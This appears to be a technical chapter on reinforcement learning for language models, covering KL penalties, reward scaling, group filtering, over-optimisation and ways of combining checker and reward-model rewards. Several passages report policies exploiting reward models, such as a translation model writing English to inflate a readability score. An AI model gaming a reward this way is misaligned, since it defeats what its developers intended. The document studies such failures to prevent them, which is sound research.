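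Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics in *G3PO*, and their results suggest that how ranking compares with GRPO depends on the kind of reward. With scores from a learned model that grades reasoning steps, ranking averaged 37.1% over seven benchmarks and GRPO averaged 36.4%. With a right-or-wrong reward, ranking averaged 36.0% and GRPO 37.4%. The differences are small and come from single runs, but they are in the expected direction.

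Right-or-wrong rewards also produce many ties, which the GOPO formula does not cover. If code breaks them arbitrarily, equally correct answers get different advantages. Pronesti and colleagues' own method gives tied answers their average rank. With right-or-wrong rewards, the advantages of correct and wrong answers then differ by 2G/(G − 1) in every group of G answers that contains both, or about 2.3 for groups of eight. These advantages equal those of GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, multiplied by that constant.

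## Replacing a rule reward with a learned reward

Suppose a team has trained a policy with PPO on mathematics problems, using a checker that gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The team now wants good explanations, which the checker can't grade, so it replaces the checker with a reward model and changes no other settings. The code still runs, because both rewards are single numbers. But the team chose many of its settings for rewards of 0 and 1, and those settings have different effects on the reward model's scale.

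### One coefficient, two very different optima

Take a problem for which half of the reference policy's answers are correct, and let β be 0.5. The KL-regularised optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β), or 7.4. The odds were even, so 88% of the answers are now correct. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives the cost of raising the share of correct answers from p to q in this way:

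KL = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ).

For p = 0.5 and q = 0.88, this is 0.33 nats. Lowering β pushes q towards 1, but the KL of the optimum never exceeds −log p, which here is log 2, or 0.69 nats. A policy that drops every wrong answer and keeps the correct ones in their old proportions makes each correct answer twice as likely, so the log-ratio is log 2 for every answer it gives. That policy already gets the highest possible reward, so moving further from the reference would add KL without adding reward. The limit rises slowly as problems get harder, to 3.0 nats if 5% of the reference answers are correct and 6.9 nats if one in a thousand is.

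Suppose the reward model's scores for answers to one prompt have a standard deviation of 2. With β still at 0.5, the Gaussian formula implies that the optimal policy has a KL divergence of 8 nats from the reference policy. The average score rises by 8 units, or four standard deviations. Only about one in 30,000 of the reference policy's answers scores that high. Bringing the KL back to 0.33 nats requires a β of about 2.5.

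| β | Checker: correct answers | Checker: KL | Reward model: rise in mean score | Reward model: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 60% | 0.02 | 1.6 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.33 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.04 | nearly 100% | 0.69 | 100 | 1,250 |
| Towards 0 | 100% | 0.69 | no limit | no limit |

Part of the gap comes from the difference in scale. A 0/1 reward with half the answers correct has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the new reward has four times the spread. Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation removes this difference. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is then 0.60 nats for the checker and 2 nats for the learned score. The remaining gap comes from the shape of the distribution, because many ordinary answers earn the checker's maximum, whereas a Gaussian score has no maximum. At β = 0.1, the divergence is still only 0.69 nats for the standardised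 checker, but it is 50 nats for the standardised score. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation therefore corrects for the change of scale but not for the learned score's lack of a maximum.

A real reward model has a highest-scoring answer to each prompt, and without a KL penalty the optimal policy would always give that answer. The policy's KL from the reference policy therefore cannot grow forever. If the answer has 100 tokens and the reference policy gives each an average probability of one half, the KL is about 69 nats, a hundred times the checker's ceiling.

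### Recipes without a KL penalty

The ceiling helps explain why so many teams can train with rule rewards and no penalty. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as an example of a common β for verifiable rewards. In the table, the checker's optimum at β = 0.04 is already almost perfect, so removing the penalty barely changes it.

*DAPO* (2025), an openly released training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, made it popular to omit the KL penalty. *DAPO* argues that a model learning to reason at length may have to move far from where it started, so the penalty is unnecessary. It also uses a rule reward, +1 or −1, because a policy can exploit a reward model. Its improvements raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 30 to 50 points on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. But the step-by-step comparison doesn't include the removal of the penalty, so it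 is unclear how much that contributed.

*UloRL* (2025) also omits the penalty when training on very long answers, and *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) sets β to 0 for simplicity, citing recent practice. The Allen Institute for AI used a β of 0.1 for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on verifiable rewards in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), but dropped the penalty in *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes this as common practice and reports no over-optimisation as a result. Olmo 3's training also uses scores from a language-model judge, so a run without a penalty can succeed even if some of its rewards don't come from rules.

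*FG-ExPO* (2026) still uses the KL penalty but adjusts its weight β to the share of correct answers in each batch, lowering it on hard batches and raising it on easy ones. In experiments for *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without a KL term when rewards were sparse, and its error rose during training. However, that term measured the distance from the policy that had generated the current batch, and the models had started from scratch. It was used to stabilise repeated updates on the same answers, not to keep a trained language model near its starting point.

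The ceiling also applies only to the optimum nearest the reference policy. Without a penalty, a policy that repeats one correct answer gets the same reward as one that gives a thousand different correct answers. Dymetman shows in a toy model that a very small penalty may not prevent the policy from collapsing onto one answer. The model writes sequences of three symbols, and nine of the 27 possible sequences pass the check. At β = 0.1, the trained policy gives a single sequence 97% of the time, because its simple architecture cannot represent the ideal mixture of all nine. The measured KL of a real run can therefore exceed −log p. If the checker is correct, the extra movement makes the answers less varied, but they still pass.

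### Settings chosen for zeros and ones

If we ignore the KL terms, a critic trained with a checker has to predict the probability that an answer will turn out correct, which lies between 0 and 1. Reward-model scores cover a much wider range. Huang and colleagues' largest reward models gave held-out scores from about −3 to 12, averaging the lowest and highest scores over four seeds. Because their training setup limits changes to the critic's prediction to 0.2 per batch, the prediction can cross the checker's range in five batches but takes about 75 to cross the reward models' 15 units.

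The critic's loss changes too, because it grows with the square of the error. If the standard deviation of the rewards rises from 0.5 to 2, typical losses become 16 times as large. If the critic shares weights with the policy, or if their gradients are clipped together, the critic's errors can outweigh the policy's updates. The team can reduce these problems by normalising the scores and by starting the critic as a copy of the reward model, which isn't possible with a rule-based checker.

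The effect of a fixed penalty also depends on the reward scale. *DAPO* adds a length penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to −1 at 20,480. With rule rewards of +1 and −1, a correct answer just inside the limit still gets about 0, which is more than the −1 for a short wrong answer. On a learned scale with a standard deviation of 2, the same penalty is only half a deviation, and a rambling answer that scores 1.5 units higher than a concise one still ends up with the higher reward. If scores for a prompt seldom differ by more than 0.1, the penalty instead outweighs the differences in score. Multiplying the penalty by the standard deviation restores its typical strength, but not the guarantee that long correct answers get more reward than short wrong ones, because a learned score has no fixed gap between right and wrong. The fixed −1 for a missing end token has the same problem,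 and its effect also depends on where the scale's zero lies.

Clipping rewards to the range from −1 to 1 does not change a checker's scores, but it can remove most of the differences between a reward model's scores. If those scores average 4.8 with a standard deviation of 1.9, as they did for Huang and colleagues' largest reward models, about 98% of answers would receive a reward of exactly 1.

### Filters that stop filtering

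Groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong contribute nothing to the update, so *DAPO* samples more prompts than it needs and discards such groups until the batch is full. Adding this filter, called dynamic sampling, raised the AIME score from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any single change in the comparison. The filter is still in use. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) describes it as keeping only prompts with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1.

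If the policy solves a problem 95% of the time, 44% of groups of 16 answers contain only correct ones, and the filter removes these groups. With a reward model in place of the checker, two differently worded answers almost never get exactly the same score, so nearly every group stays in the batch.

The effect on group filtering depends on the filter's condition. *DAPO* counts the answers that match a known solution, a count that is undefined for a learned score. *Olmo 3* removes groups whose rewards have zero standard deviation. This test still runs after the swap but rarely removes a group. The groups it used to discard, in which every answer is about equally good or equally bad, now stay in training, and dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies the small differences between their scores.

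A substitute filter could discard groups whose standard deviation falls below a threshold, set near the typical size of the reward model's errors. That size is hard to measure, and a threshold in raw score units stops being valid when the reward model changes. Methods that depend on a success rate also need a substitute for it. *FG-ExPO* uses the success rate to adjust β and to favour problems the policy solves about half the time.

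### How true quality rises and falls

A KL of 8 nats instead of 0.33 would be harmless if a higher score always meant a better answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tested how far this holds, using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and graded its answers with the gold model. As the KL grew, the gold score rose and then fell, even though the proxy score kept climbing.

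For PPO, the curve

gold score gain = d (a − b log d), where d = √KL,

fitted the results well, except close to zero. The numbers a and b depend on the reward model and its data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at log d = a/b − 1. The gain is back to zero at log d = a/b, where d is e times as large and the KL is e², or 7.4, times as large. So on the fitted curve, a run that goes 7.4 times past the best KL has lost everything it gained. Larger proxies gave better gold scores, as did more comparisons, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons taught a proxy almost nothing.

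The swap in the example multiplies the KL by 24, but a KL of 8 nats is not dangerous in itself. Ziegler and colleagues deliberately aimed for 6 to 10 nats. Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL than best-of-n sampling, both for useful optimisation and for over-optimisation, so the KL at which the peak occurs depends on the method as well as the reward model.

To compare proxies with arbitrary zeros and units, the researchers shifted each one so that the initial policy's answers averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. The training labels always favoured the answer with the higher gold score, however small the difference, so they did not reflect how close a comparison was. To correct the proxies' units, the researchers therefore rescaled each proxy to fit the gold model's probabilities on held-out pairs. They made all these adjustments after training and argue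 that making them earlier would probably have changed little, because the Adam optimiser is insensitive to the scale of the loss. This is reasonable for their main experiments, which had no KL penalty. With a penalty, the unit would have affected how far each policy moved from the initial one.

In a separate test with several penalty strengths, the gold score depended only on the KL the policy had reached. A stronger penalty gave a higher proxy score at the same KL but no measurable gain in gold score, so its effect was much like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings, and newer results suggest that how the policy reaches a given KL also matters. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares two methods that in theory have the same optimum: resetting the reference policy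 each round and dividing β by the round number. Lowering β worked better than keeping it fixed, but resetting the reference worked better still, perhaps because it keeps the policy near answers that the reward model had already scored reliably. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that, for a model with 1 billion parameters, raising β kept the KL low but held back useful changes along with harmful ones. A method that suppressed only the updates on which the reward model seemed unreliable reached a higher peak gold score.

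Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. In a September 2026 follow-up, Aouad and colleagues gave one, the logarithmic KL budget. For their smallest proxy, with 0.6 billion parameters, √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the experiments are stronger evidence that the score grows slowly with M than that it follows √(log M) exactly. The pattern also held when noise changed a third of the labels.

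This changes how to choose a budget, but it doesn't fully explain the older result. The theory gives an upper bound on the achievable gain, which accounts for a plateau but not a fall. The experiments also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool instead of training a policy. Their largest selection, the best of 8,192 answers, corresponds to 8 nats, so they provide little evidence about runs that go much further.

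The two 1-billion-parameter runs by Huang and colleagues that won less than 20% of comparisons did go much further, ending about 50 and 85 nats from the reference policy. With a correct checker, the nearest optimum could be 50 nats away only if the reference policy succeeded about twice in 10²² attempts. The two policies had also moved towards preferences that the judge, GPT-3.5, did not share. Reward models of this size agreed with it on only about 40% of comparisons, while the two larger sizes agreed on 73% and 77%.

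### Errors that rescaling cannot repair

Rescaling can bring the KL back to 0.33 nats, but it doesn't change how the answers rank. If a reward model gives higher scores to text without spaces, that text still scores higher after every score is divided by four. A stricter KL penalty only limits how far the policy moves towards such text.

Gao and colleagues work out the mildest kind of error, in which the score equals true quality plus independent Gaussian noise. An answer that scores above average is then partly better and partly lucky, and the expected gain in quality is the fraction

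variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

of the gain in score. If quality has a variance of 3 and noise a variance of 1, the score has a standard deviation of 2, as in the swap example, and a rise of 8 units means an expected improvement of 6. Dividing the scores by any constant leaves the fraction at three quarters. Under these assumptions more optimisation always helps, only less than the score suggests. The measured curves fell, so the proxies must have had other errors, such as high scores for unusual answers unlike those in their training data.

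A checker's KL ceiling does not help if the checker accepts some incorrect answers. At the KL-regularised optimum, all accepted answers keep their relative proportions, so the policy has the same ratio of false passes to correct answers as the reference policy. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) tested whether this holds in training without a KL penalty. A small network learned 64 single-digit multiplications from a checker that also accepted one wrong answer per problem. Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the accepted ones. After training, that share fell to 2.5% when each problem had a different accepted wrong answer. When all the problems had the same one, the share averaged 16.0%, though it varied widely between seeds and was far higher with a larger learning rate.

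Because the network shares its weights across problems, every prompt reinforces an answer that is wrongly rewarded everywhere, while training on all the other prompts suppresses an answer that is wrongly rewarded on only one. Reward models often make errors that apply to thousands of prompts, such as scoring long answers or lists too highly. If the multiplication result carries over to language models, these are the errors that training is most likely to amplify.

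### From a learned reward to a rule

The reverse swap usually makes the policy change too little. With a β of 2.5, which suits scores with a standard deviation of 2, training raises the share of correct answers only from 50% to 60% when the reward is 0 or 1. The right β also depends on how hard the problems are. Dymetman calculates that reaching 90% correct requires a β of 0.45 if the reference policy is right half the time, but 0.23 if it is right 10% of the time. He suggests choosing a target success rate and deriving β from it, which requires only an estimate of the current rate.

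Ties become common again with a 0/1 checker, so the team should filter out groups with identical rewards. It should also check that the policy solves some of the problems, because the checker gives eight failed attempts the same reward, whereas a reward model can still rank them.

### What to measure before a swap

A starting value for β can be calculated from s, the within-prompt standard deviation of the new scores under the reference policy. If the scores are Gaussian, a target KL divergence of K nats gives β = s/√(2K). Two answers per prompt are enough to estimate s, and with 200 prompts the error is about 5% under the same assumption. s can also be used to rescale length penalties, clipping bounds and the limit on the critic's changes.

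To measure how many groups the old filter discarded, the team should sample groups of the size used in training and count those in which all rewards are identical, under both the checker and the reward model, after any rounding and clipping. If the rate drops from 40% to zero, the filter used to discard 40% of groups, all of which will now affect the policy. Reading a few of the groups with the smallest standard deviations shows whether the reward model is ranking real differences.

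Neither measurement predicts how far training will move the policy, because most runs stop before the optimum. A short run with each reward, using the same learning rate and number of batches, gives a direct comparison. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A run that reaches 0.5 nats after 100 batches would therefore reach about 50 nats after 1,000.

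The reward model's own score cannot show when quality starts to fall, so people or an independent model should compare answers from several checkpoints. Running the old checker on mathematics problems throughout the new training also helps and takes very little compute. A falling success rate alongside a rising reward-model score is an early sign that the policy has moved too far.

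## Adding rule rewards and learned rewards together

A team that wants both correct answers and good explanations can keep its checker and add the reward model's score to the checker's result. But the two rewards have different units, and the one that varies more among the answers to a prompt largely determines what the policy learns.

### The larger spread decides

Suppose half the answers to a problem are correct, so the checker's 0/1 reward has a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose also that the reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 3 and are unrelated to correctness. The variances add, so the sum of the two rewards has a standard deviation of √(0.25 + 9) = 3.04. Its correlation with the checker's reward is 0.5/3.04, or 0.16, and its correlation with the reward model's score is 3/3.04, or 0.99. If the scores are Gaussian, a random wrong answer gets a higher total than a random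 correct one 41% of the time.

Normalising the total afterwards doesn't help. GRPO shifts and rescales every total in the group in the same way, which doesn't change their order or the correlations. Dr. GRPO doesn't change these either, since it only skips dividing by the group's standard deviation.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive the general formula. For large groups, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

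(σᵢ² + the covariances of reward i with the other rewards) / (σ σᵢ),

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i and σ that of the total. Without covariances this is σᵢ/σ, as in the example. If the reward model's scores instead have a correlation of 0.4 with correctness, the total's correlation with the checker rises to 0.53, mostly because the reward model already favours correct answers. If that correlation is −0.2, the total's correlation with the checker is −0.03. Training on the sum would then slightly discourage correct answers, even though the sum includes a reward for them.

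Multiplying the checker's reward by six would give the two rewards equal spreads in this example. The right factor changes with the reward model's unit and with the share of correct answers, which differs between problems. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), a paper on image generation, calls the weights of such a sum extremely hard to tune.

### Normalising each reward before adding

MO-GRPO standardises every reward within the group and adds the results:

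A = Σᵢ (rᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ,

where mᵢ and sᵢ are the group's mean and standard deviation for reward i. If K rewards are unrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, which is 0.71 for two. Changing the zero or the unit of any one reward has no effect.

The table applies both methods to four answers, two of them correct.

| Answer | Checker | Score | Sum first, then normalise | Normalise first, then sum |
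|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −1.39 | −0.34 |
| B | 1 | 3 | −0.28 | 0.55 |
| C | 0 | 7 | 1.39 | 0.34 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0.28 | −0.55 |

If the program adds the rewards before normalising them, training encourages both wrong answers and discourages both correct ones. If it normalises each reward separately first, the better-explained correct answer gets the highest advantage. However, wrong answer C still has a positive advantage and correct answer A a negative one, because the method gives the two rewards equal influence.

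Ichihara and colleagues first tested MO-GRPO in a simulation with 50 options and three rewards. The rewards were about equally informative on average, but their noise had standard deviations of roughly 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO and Dr. GRPO improved the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO improved all three. The widest spread came from noise, so a large spread doesn't mean that a reward is more informative.

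They then trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with two rewards, a readability score and BLEURT, which is a learned measure of translation accuracy. The readability score varied more, and GRPO raised it at the expense of accuracy. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters eventually wrote simple English instead of Japanese, and one example got a readability score of 0.99. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, this GRPO-trained model won 35.6% of comparisons against the untrained model, while the one trained with MO-GRPO won 68.8%.

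When translating into Chinese, the Llama model trained with GRPO produced outputs that were not in Chinese 68.7% of the time, compared with 5.6% for MO-GRPO. Adding a large penalty for the wrong language reduced these shares to 1.2% and 0.6%, and the win rates became 71.5% and 74.0%. So most of MO-GRPO's advantage came from avoiding a loophole in the readability score, which the penalty could also close.

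The test closest to the team's problem combined a learned reward model that tends to prefer long answers with a rule reward for matching a reference answer's length. With a Qwen model, GRPO raised the reward-model score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered the length reward from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO ended at 5.51 and 0.44, close to its starting scores. The researchers consider this the right outcome when two equally important rewards conflict. However, equal weights can leave a policy with little to learn, because two perfectly opposed rewards cancel after normalisation.

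### GDPO and the argument about lost distinctions

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, use the same separate normalisation, then standardise the summed advantages over the whole batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. They argue that GRPO loses distinctions between combinations of rewards. Suppose a group has two answers, each scored by two 0/1 rewards. GRPO gives advantages of −1 and 1 whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, although the better answer in the second case met both goals. Before the batch step, separate normalisation gives −1 and 1 in the first case and −2 and 2 in the second.

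Removing GRPO's division also distinguishes these two cases. Liu, Dong and colleagues reply that in larger groups this produces only slightly more distinct advantage values than GRPO, while GDPO produces many more. With equal weights, GDPO gives zero advantages, as GRPO does, for rewards of (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose totals are all 1. When two rewards add up to a constant, their standardised values are exact opposites and cancel. Liu, Dong and colleagues mistakenly give this as another example, saying that the advantages would be non-zero under GDPO.

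Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to continuous rewards in *BalCapRL*. They prove that once the rewards are added, an answer's advantage depends only on its total, so answers with the same total get the same advantage even if they make different trade-offs. This is true of any sum, and it is the right result if the weights express what the engineer wants. The stronger case for separate normalisation is that the weights usually don't express this, because a reward's influence also depends on its spread, which nobody chose.

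The experiments provide better support than the counting. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over five runs, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. GRPO without division by the group's standard deviation reached 29.3% accuracy and never produced the correct format. A likely reason is that this division had magnified the small format reward in groups where only the format varied.

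In the mathematics experiments, one reward was for correct answers and another for answers of at most 4,000 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model solved 29.4% of AIME problems after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO. It exceeded the length limit 6.5% of the time after GDPO and 10.8% after GRPO. The model had solved 29.8% before training, so GDPO mainly avoided the loss of accuracy that occurred when GRPO shortened the answers. With a 7-billion-parameter model, GDPO scored 2.9 points higher than GRPO on AIME but was within a point of it on the other four benchmarks.

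### Tests by other groups

Results from other researchers in 2026 are mixed. Ye and colleagues combined rewards for the correctness, coverage and language of image captions, and reported that normalising each reward separately beat GRPO. *Arena-T2I Hard* used GDPO to train an image generator on faithfulness to the prompt and on PickScore, a learned preference score. Training on both rewards raised faithfulness by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%. Training on faithfulness alone raised it by 6.8% and lowered PickScore, while training on PickScore alone lowered faithfulness.

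In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) found almost no difference on code. They trained Qwen models on seven weighted rewards, from valid syntax to passing every test, and averaged the share of problems solved across four benchmarks.

| Parameters | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 25.96 | 25.95 | 28.05 |
| 1.5 billion | 35.59 | 35.40 | 36.39 |
| 3 billion | 43.29 | 43.41 | 45.56 |
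| 7 billion | 47.28 | 48.88 | 51.49 |

CorrGRPO keeps GRPO's weighted sum of rewards but divides by the square root of the sum of all the correlations between rewards, instead of by the total's standard deviation. The rewards therefore have the same relative influence as in GRPO, and the one with the largest spread can still dominate. Because the new divisor does not depend on the rewards' scale, a group of near-ties keeps its small advantages, much as it would without any division. CorrGRPO's gains suggest that the size of each group's update mattered more in this test than the balance between rewards.

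The clearest failure comes from *What Broke & Why*, which describes four attempts to normalise five rewards separately when training a search agent. None beat an earlier run that combined the rewards into one number, in which the rewards other than correctness counted only to the extent that the answer was correct. This is weak evidence against GDPO itself, because the attempts used a home-made variant of it, one was unstable and another ran out of memory. The book attributes the results to correlated rewards whose updates partly cancelled. That explanation fits the cost penalty, since thorough searches produce better answers but cost more, but not the reward for grounding answers in sources, which rose along with correctness and should have reinforced it.

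### When equal influence is the wrong weight

Normalising each reward separately discards their relative sizes, even if an engineer chose those sizes deliberately. In *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) train a search agent with GDPO. A correct answer earns up to 1, and the agent can earn bonuses of 0.1 for sending several queries at once and for extracting the right evidence. After standardisation, a bonus of 0.1 has the same effect as a bonus of 10, so only weights applied after normalisation can make the bonuses count for less than the answer.

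The method also magnifies a reward that hardly varies. If 98% of answers pass a check, the reward's standard deviation is √(0.98 × 0.02) = 0.14, so dividing by it magnifies differences about sevenfold. In a group of 16 with one failure, the failed answer gets −3.87 from this check, whereas a wrong answer in an evenly split group gets −1. Such a large penalty may be desirable if the rare failure is dangerous advice, but not if it is a misplaced tag.

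Zhu, Su and Liu (2026), in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, propose the same normalisation under another name because they think a format reward that saturates early dominates the total. But in GRPO, a reward that every answer earns cancels out when the group's mean is subtracted. Separate normalisation restores rare failures to full weight. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) relies on the small constant in the denominator to stabilise a nearly constant reward. This works if all the answers pass, but with one failure in 16, the standard deviation is 0.24 and a constant of 0.000001 has almost no effect.

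Learned rewards have the same problem, because standardising near-ties gives the reward model's errors as much influence as the checker.

Ichihara and colleagues note that equal weights are unsuitable when one goal matters more, such as safety over style, or when one reward is less reliable. They suggest weighting the standardised rewards but leave the choice of weights to future work. They also tested normalising with fixed constants computed from older translation data. This prevented exploitation of the readability score about as well as MO-GRPO did, and they conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising within each group. Fixed constants also remedy the magnification, although they were tested for a different purpose. With a fixed divisor of 0.5, the penalty for each failure stays the same even when answers come to pass a check 98% of the time. However, constants computed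 from one collection of texts may not suit another.

Liu, Dong and colleagues tried weighting the rewards after normalising them and found the weights unreliable when one goal was much easier than the other. Reducing the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit. Only a weight of 0.25 made the model exceed it clearly more often.

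### Keeping the checker in charge

A gate, which gives the length reward only if the answer is also correct, worked better. With GDPO, the gate raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the 55.4% it had before training, but also raised the share of answers over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO and the same gate, accuracy was 53.3% and 29.2% of answers were too long. The gate also made the effect of changing the weight more predictable.

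A gate can control a learned judgement in the same way. *Decomposer* (Kim, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to turn recorded notes into music programs. One reward is calculated in code from how well the result reproduces the notes, and the other comes from a language model that judges readability with 12 yes-or-no questions. If the music program doesn't run, both rewards become a fixed penalty, and GDPO then normalises them separately. The penalty prevents broken code from earning a reward for readability, but one failure can shrink the differences in advantage among the working programs. If three working programs score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in a group of their own, the best gets an advantage 2.45 higher than the worst. Adding a failed program with a reward of −1 to the group reduces that gap to 0.27.

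A gate that sets the learned reward to zero can't rank wrong answers. A design best known from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math models ranks all the answers while ensuring that no wrong one beats a correct one. It squashes the reward model's score r with a sigmoid and combines it with the checker's result c:

c − 1 + σ(αr).

Correct answers get a reward between 0 and 1, and wrong ones between −1 and 0. With α = 0.5, answers A to D in the earlier table get 0.62, 0.82, −0.03 and −0.08. But without a reference score, the prompt offset still affects the reward. Adding 10 to all four scores would give both A and B more than 0.99.

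Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, remove the offset as well. Their method, HERO, separates the answers that the checker accepts from those it rejects, and rescales the reward-model scores within each set. Let u be an answer's position between the lowest score in its set (0) and the highest (1). The reward is

−a + 2au for a rejected answer, and 1 − b + 2bu for an accepted one.

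With a = b = 0.05, answers A to D get 0.95, 1.05, 0.05 and −0.05. As long as a + b is less than 1, every answer that passes the checker scores higher than every answer that fails it.

Tao and colleagues wanted the extra signal from a reward model because rule-based checkers miss some correct answers. On 750 answers to problems that are hard to grade automatically, the best of three rule-based checkers accepted no wrong answers but only 68.4% of the correct ones. A mathematics reward model with a low threshold accepted 91.7% of the correct answers, but nearly a third of the answers it accepted were wrong. Tao and colleagues report that simply mixing the two rewards tended to make training unstable.

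A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on 2,000 problems at a time. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on test problems that are easy or hard to check.

| Training problems | Test problems | Reward model | Checker | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to check | Hard | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Easy | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to check | Hard | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
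| Mixed | Easy | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Mixed | Hard | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

HERO did best in every row. Ranking the rejected answers helped more than ranking the accepted ones, which makes sense if some of the rejected answers are correct. A narrow range of a = 0.05 worked best on easily checked problems, and a wider range of 0.1 or 0.2 worked best on mixed ones. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 72-billion-parameter one brought no clear benefit.

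HERO's narrow ranges limit the reward model's influence only in groups that contain both accepted and rejected answers. If the checker accepts every answer, their order depends only on the reward model's scores, and dividing by the group's standard deviation stretches even a range of 0.1 to the same spread as in any other group. Tao and colleagues see this as an advantage, because such groups would otherwise provide no training signal. But even two almost equally good answers end up at opposite ends of the normalised range.

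HERO also multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by a weight between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the reward-model scores vary more. Tao and colleagues credit this weight with raising accuracy from 69.4% to 73.2% on one set of 250 hard problems. Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which would cancel the weight, so the weight can work only if the training code skips that division.

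Other developers have limited the mixture or avoided it. DeepSeek-R1 adds rule rewards for accuracy and format, and its developers introduced a learned preference reward only late in training because they feared the policy would exploit it. The Allen Institute for AI tried adding reward-model scores to the verifiable reward for Tülu 3 but got better results from the verifiable reward alone. For safety training, OpenAI kept the sum but fitted the weights of its rule rewards to ranked example answers with the reward model's score already in the total, so the weights account for that score's scale.

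### Sums that act as a logical AND

In an ordinary sum, a very good score on one property can make up for a poor score on another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, who derived the log-sigmoid reward, show that adding transformed scores largely prevents this. Here an answer is good on a property if it beats that property's reference answer. If the judgements on different properties are independent for a given prompt and answer, the chance that the answer is good on all of them is the product of the separate chances. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the reward is

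Σᵢ log σ( rᵢ(x, y) − rᵢ,ref(x) ).

In the paper's example, a balanced answer beats the reference 90% of the time on both properties, while a lopsided answer beats it 45% of the time on the first property and 99% on the second. Measured relative to the reference for each property, the raw scores add up to 2.20 + 2.20 = 4.39 for the balanced answer and −0.20 + 4.60 = 4.39 for the lopsided one, so training on the raw sum favours neither. The chance of being good on both properties is 0.81 for the balanced answer and 0.45 for the lopsided one. At β = 1, training on the transformed sum therefore multiplies the odds of the balanced answer relative to the lopsided one by 1.8.

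When Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained models to be both helpful and harmless, policies trained on the sum of transformed rewards did better at every KL divergence they compared. Policies trained on the sum of raw rewards usually did worse on one of the two properties.

Normalising the transformed sum within a group preserves this interpretation, because dividing the whole sum only changes the effective KL coefficient for that prompt. Normalising each term separately does not preserve it, because it raises each property's probability to a different power.

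The same reasoning suggests how much weight to give a checker. If the checker were always right, an answer it rejected would have no chance of being good on both counts, and the logarithm of zero would exclude it completely. But real checkers make mistakes, and the error rates that Tao and colleagues report for their best checker imply that about a quarter of the answers it rejected were correct. Rejection should then subtract log 4, or about 1.4, from a log-sigmoid reward. A correct answer that was wrongly rejected could still score higher than the alternatives if its explanation was much better. On easier problems, where rejected answers are almost always wrong, the penalty should be larger.
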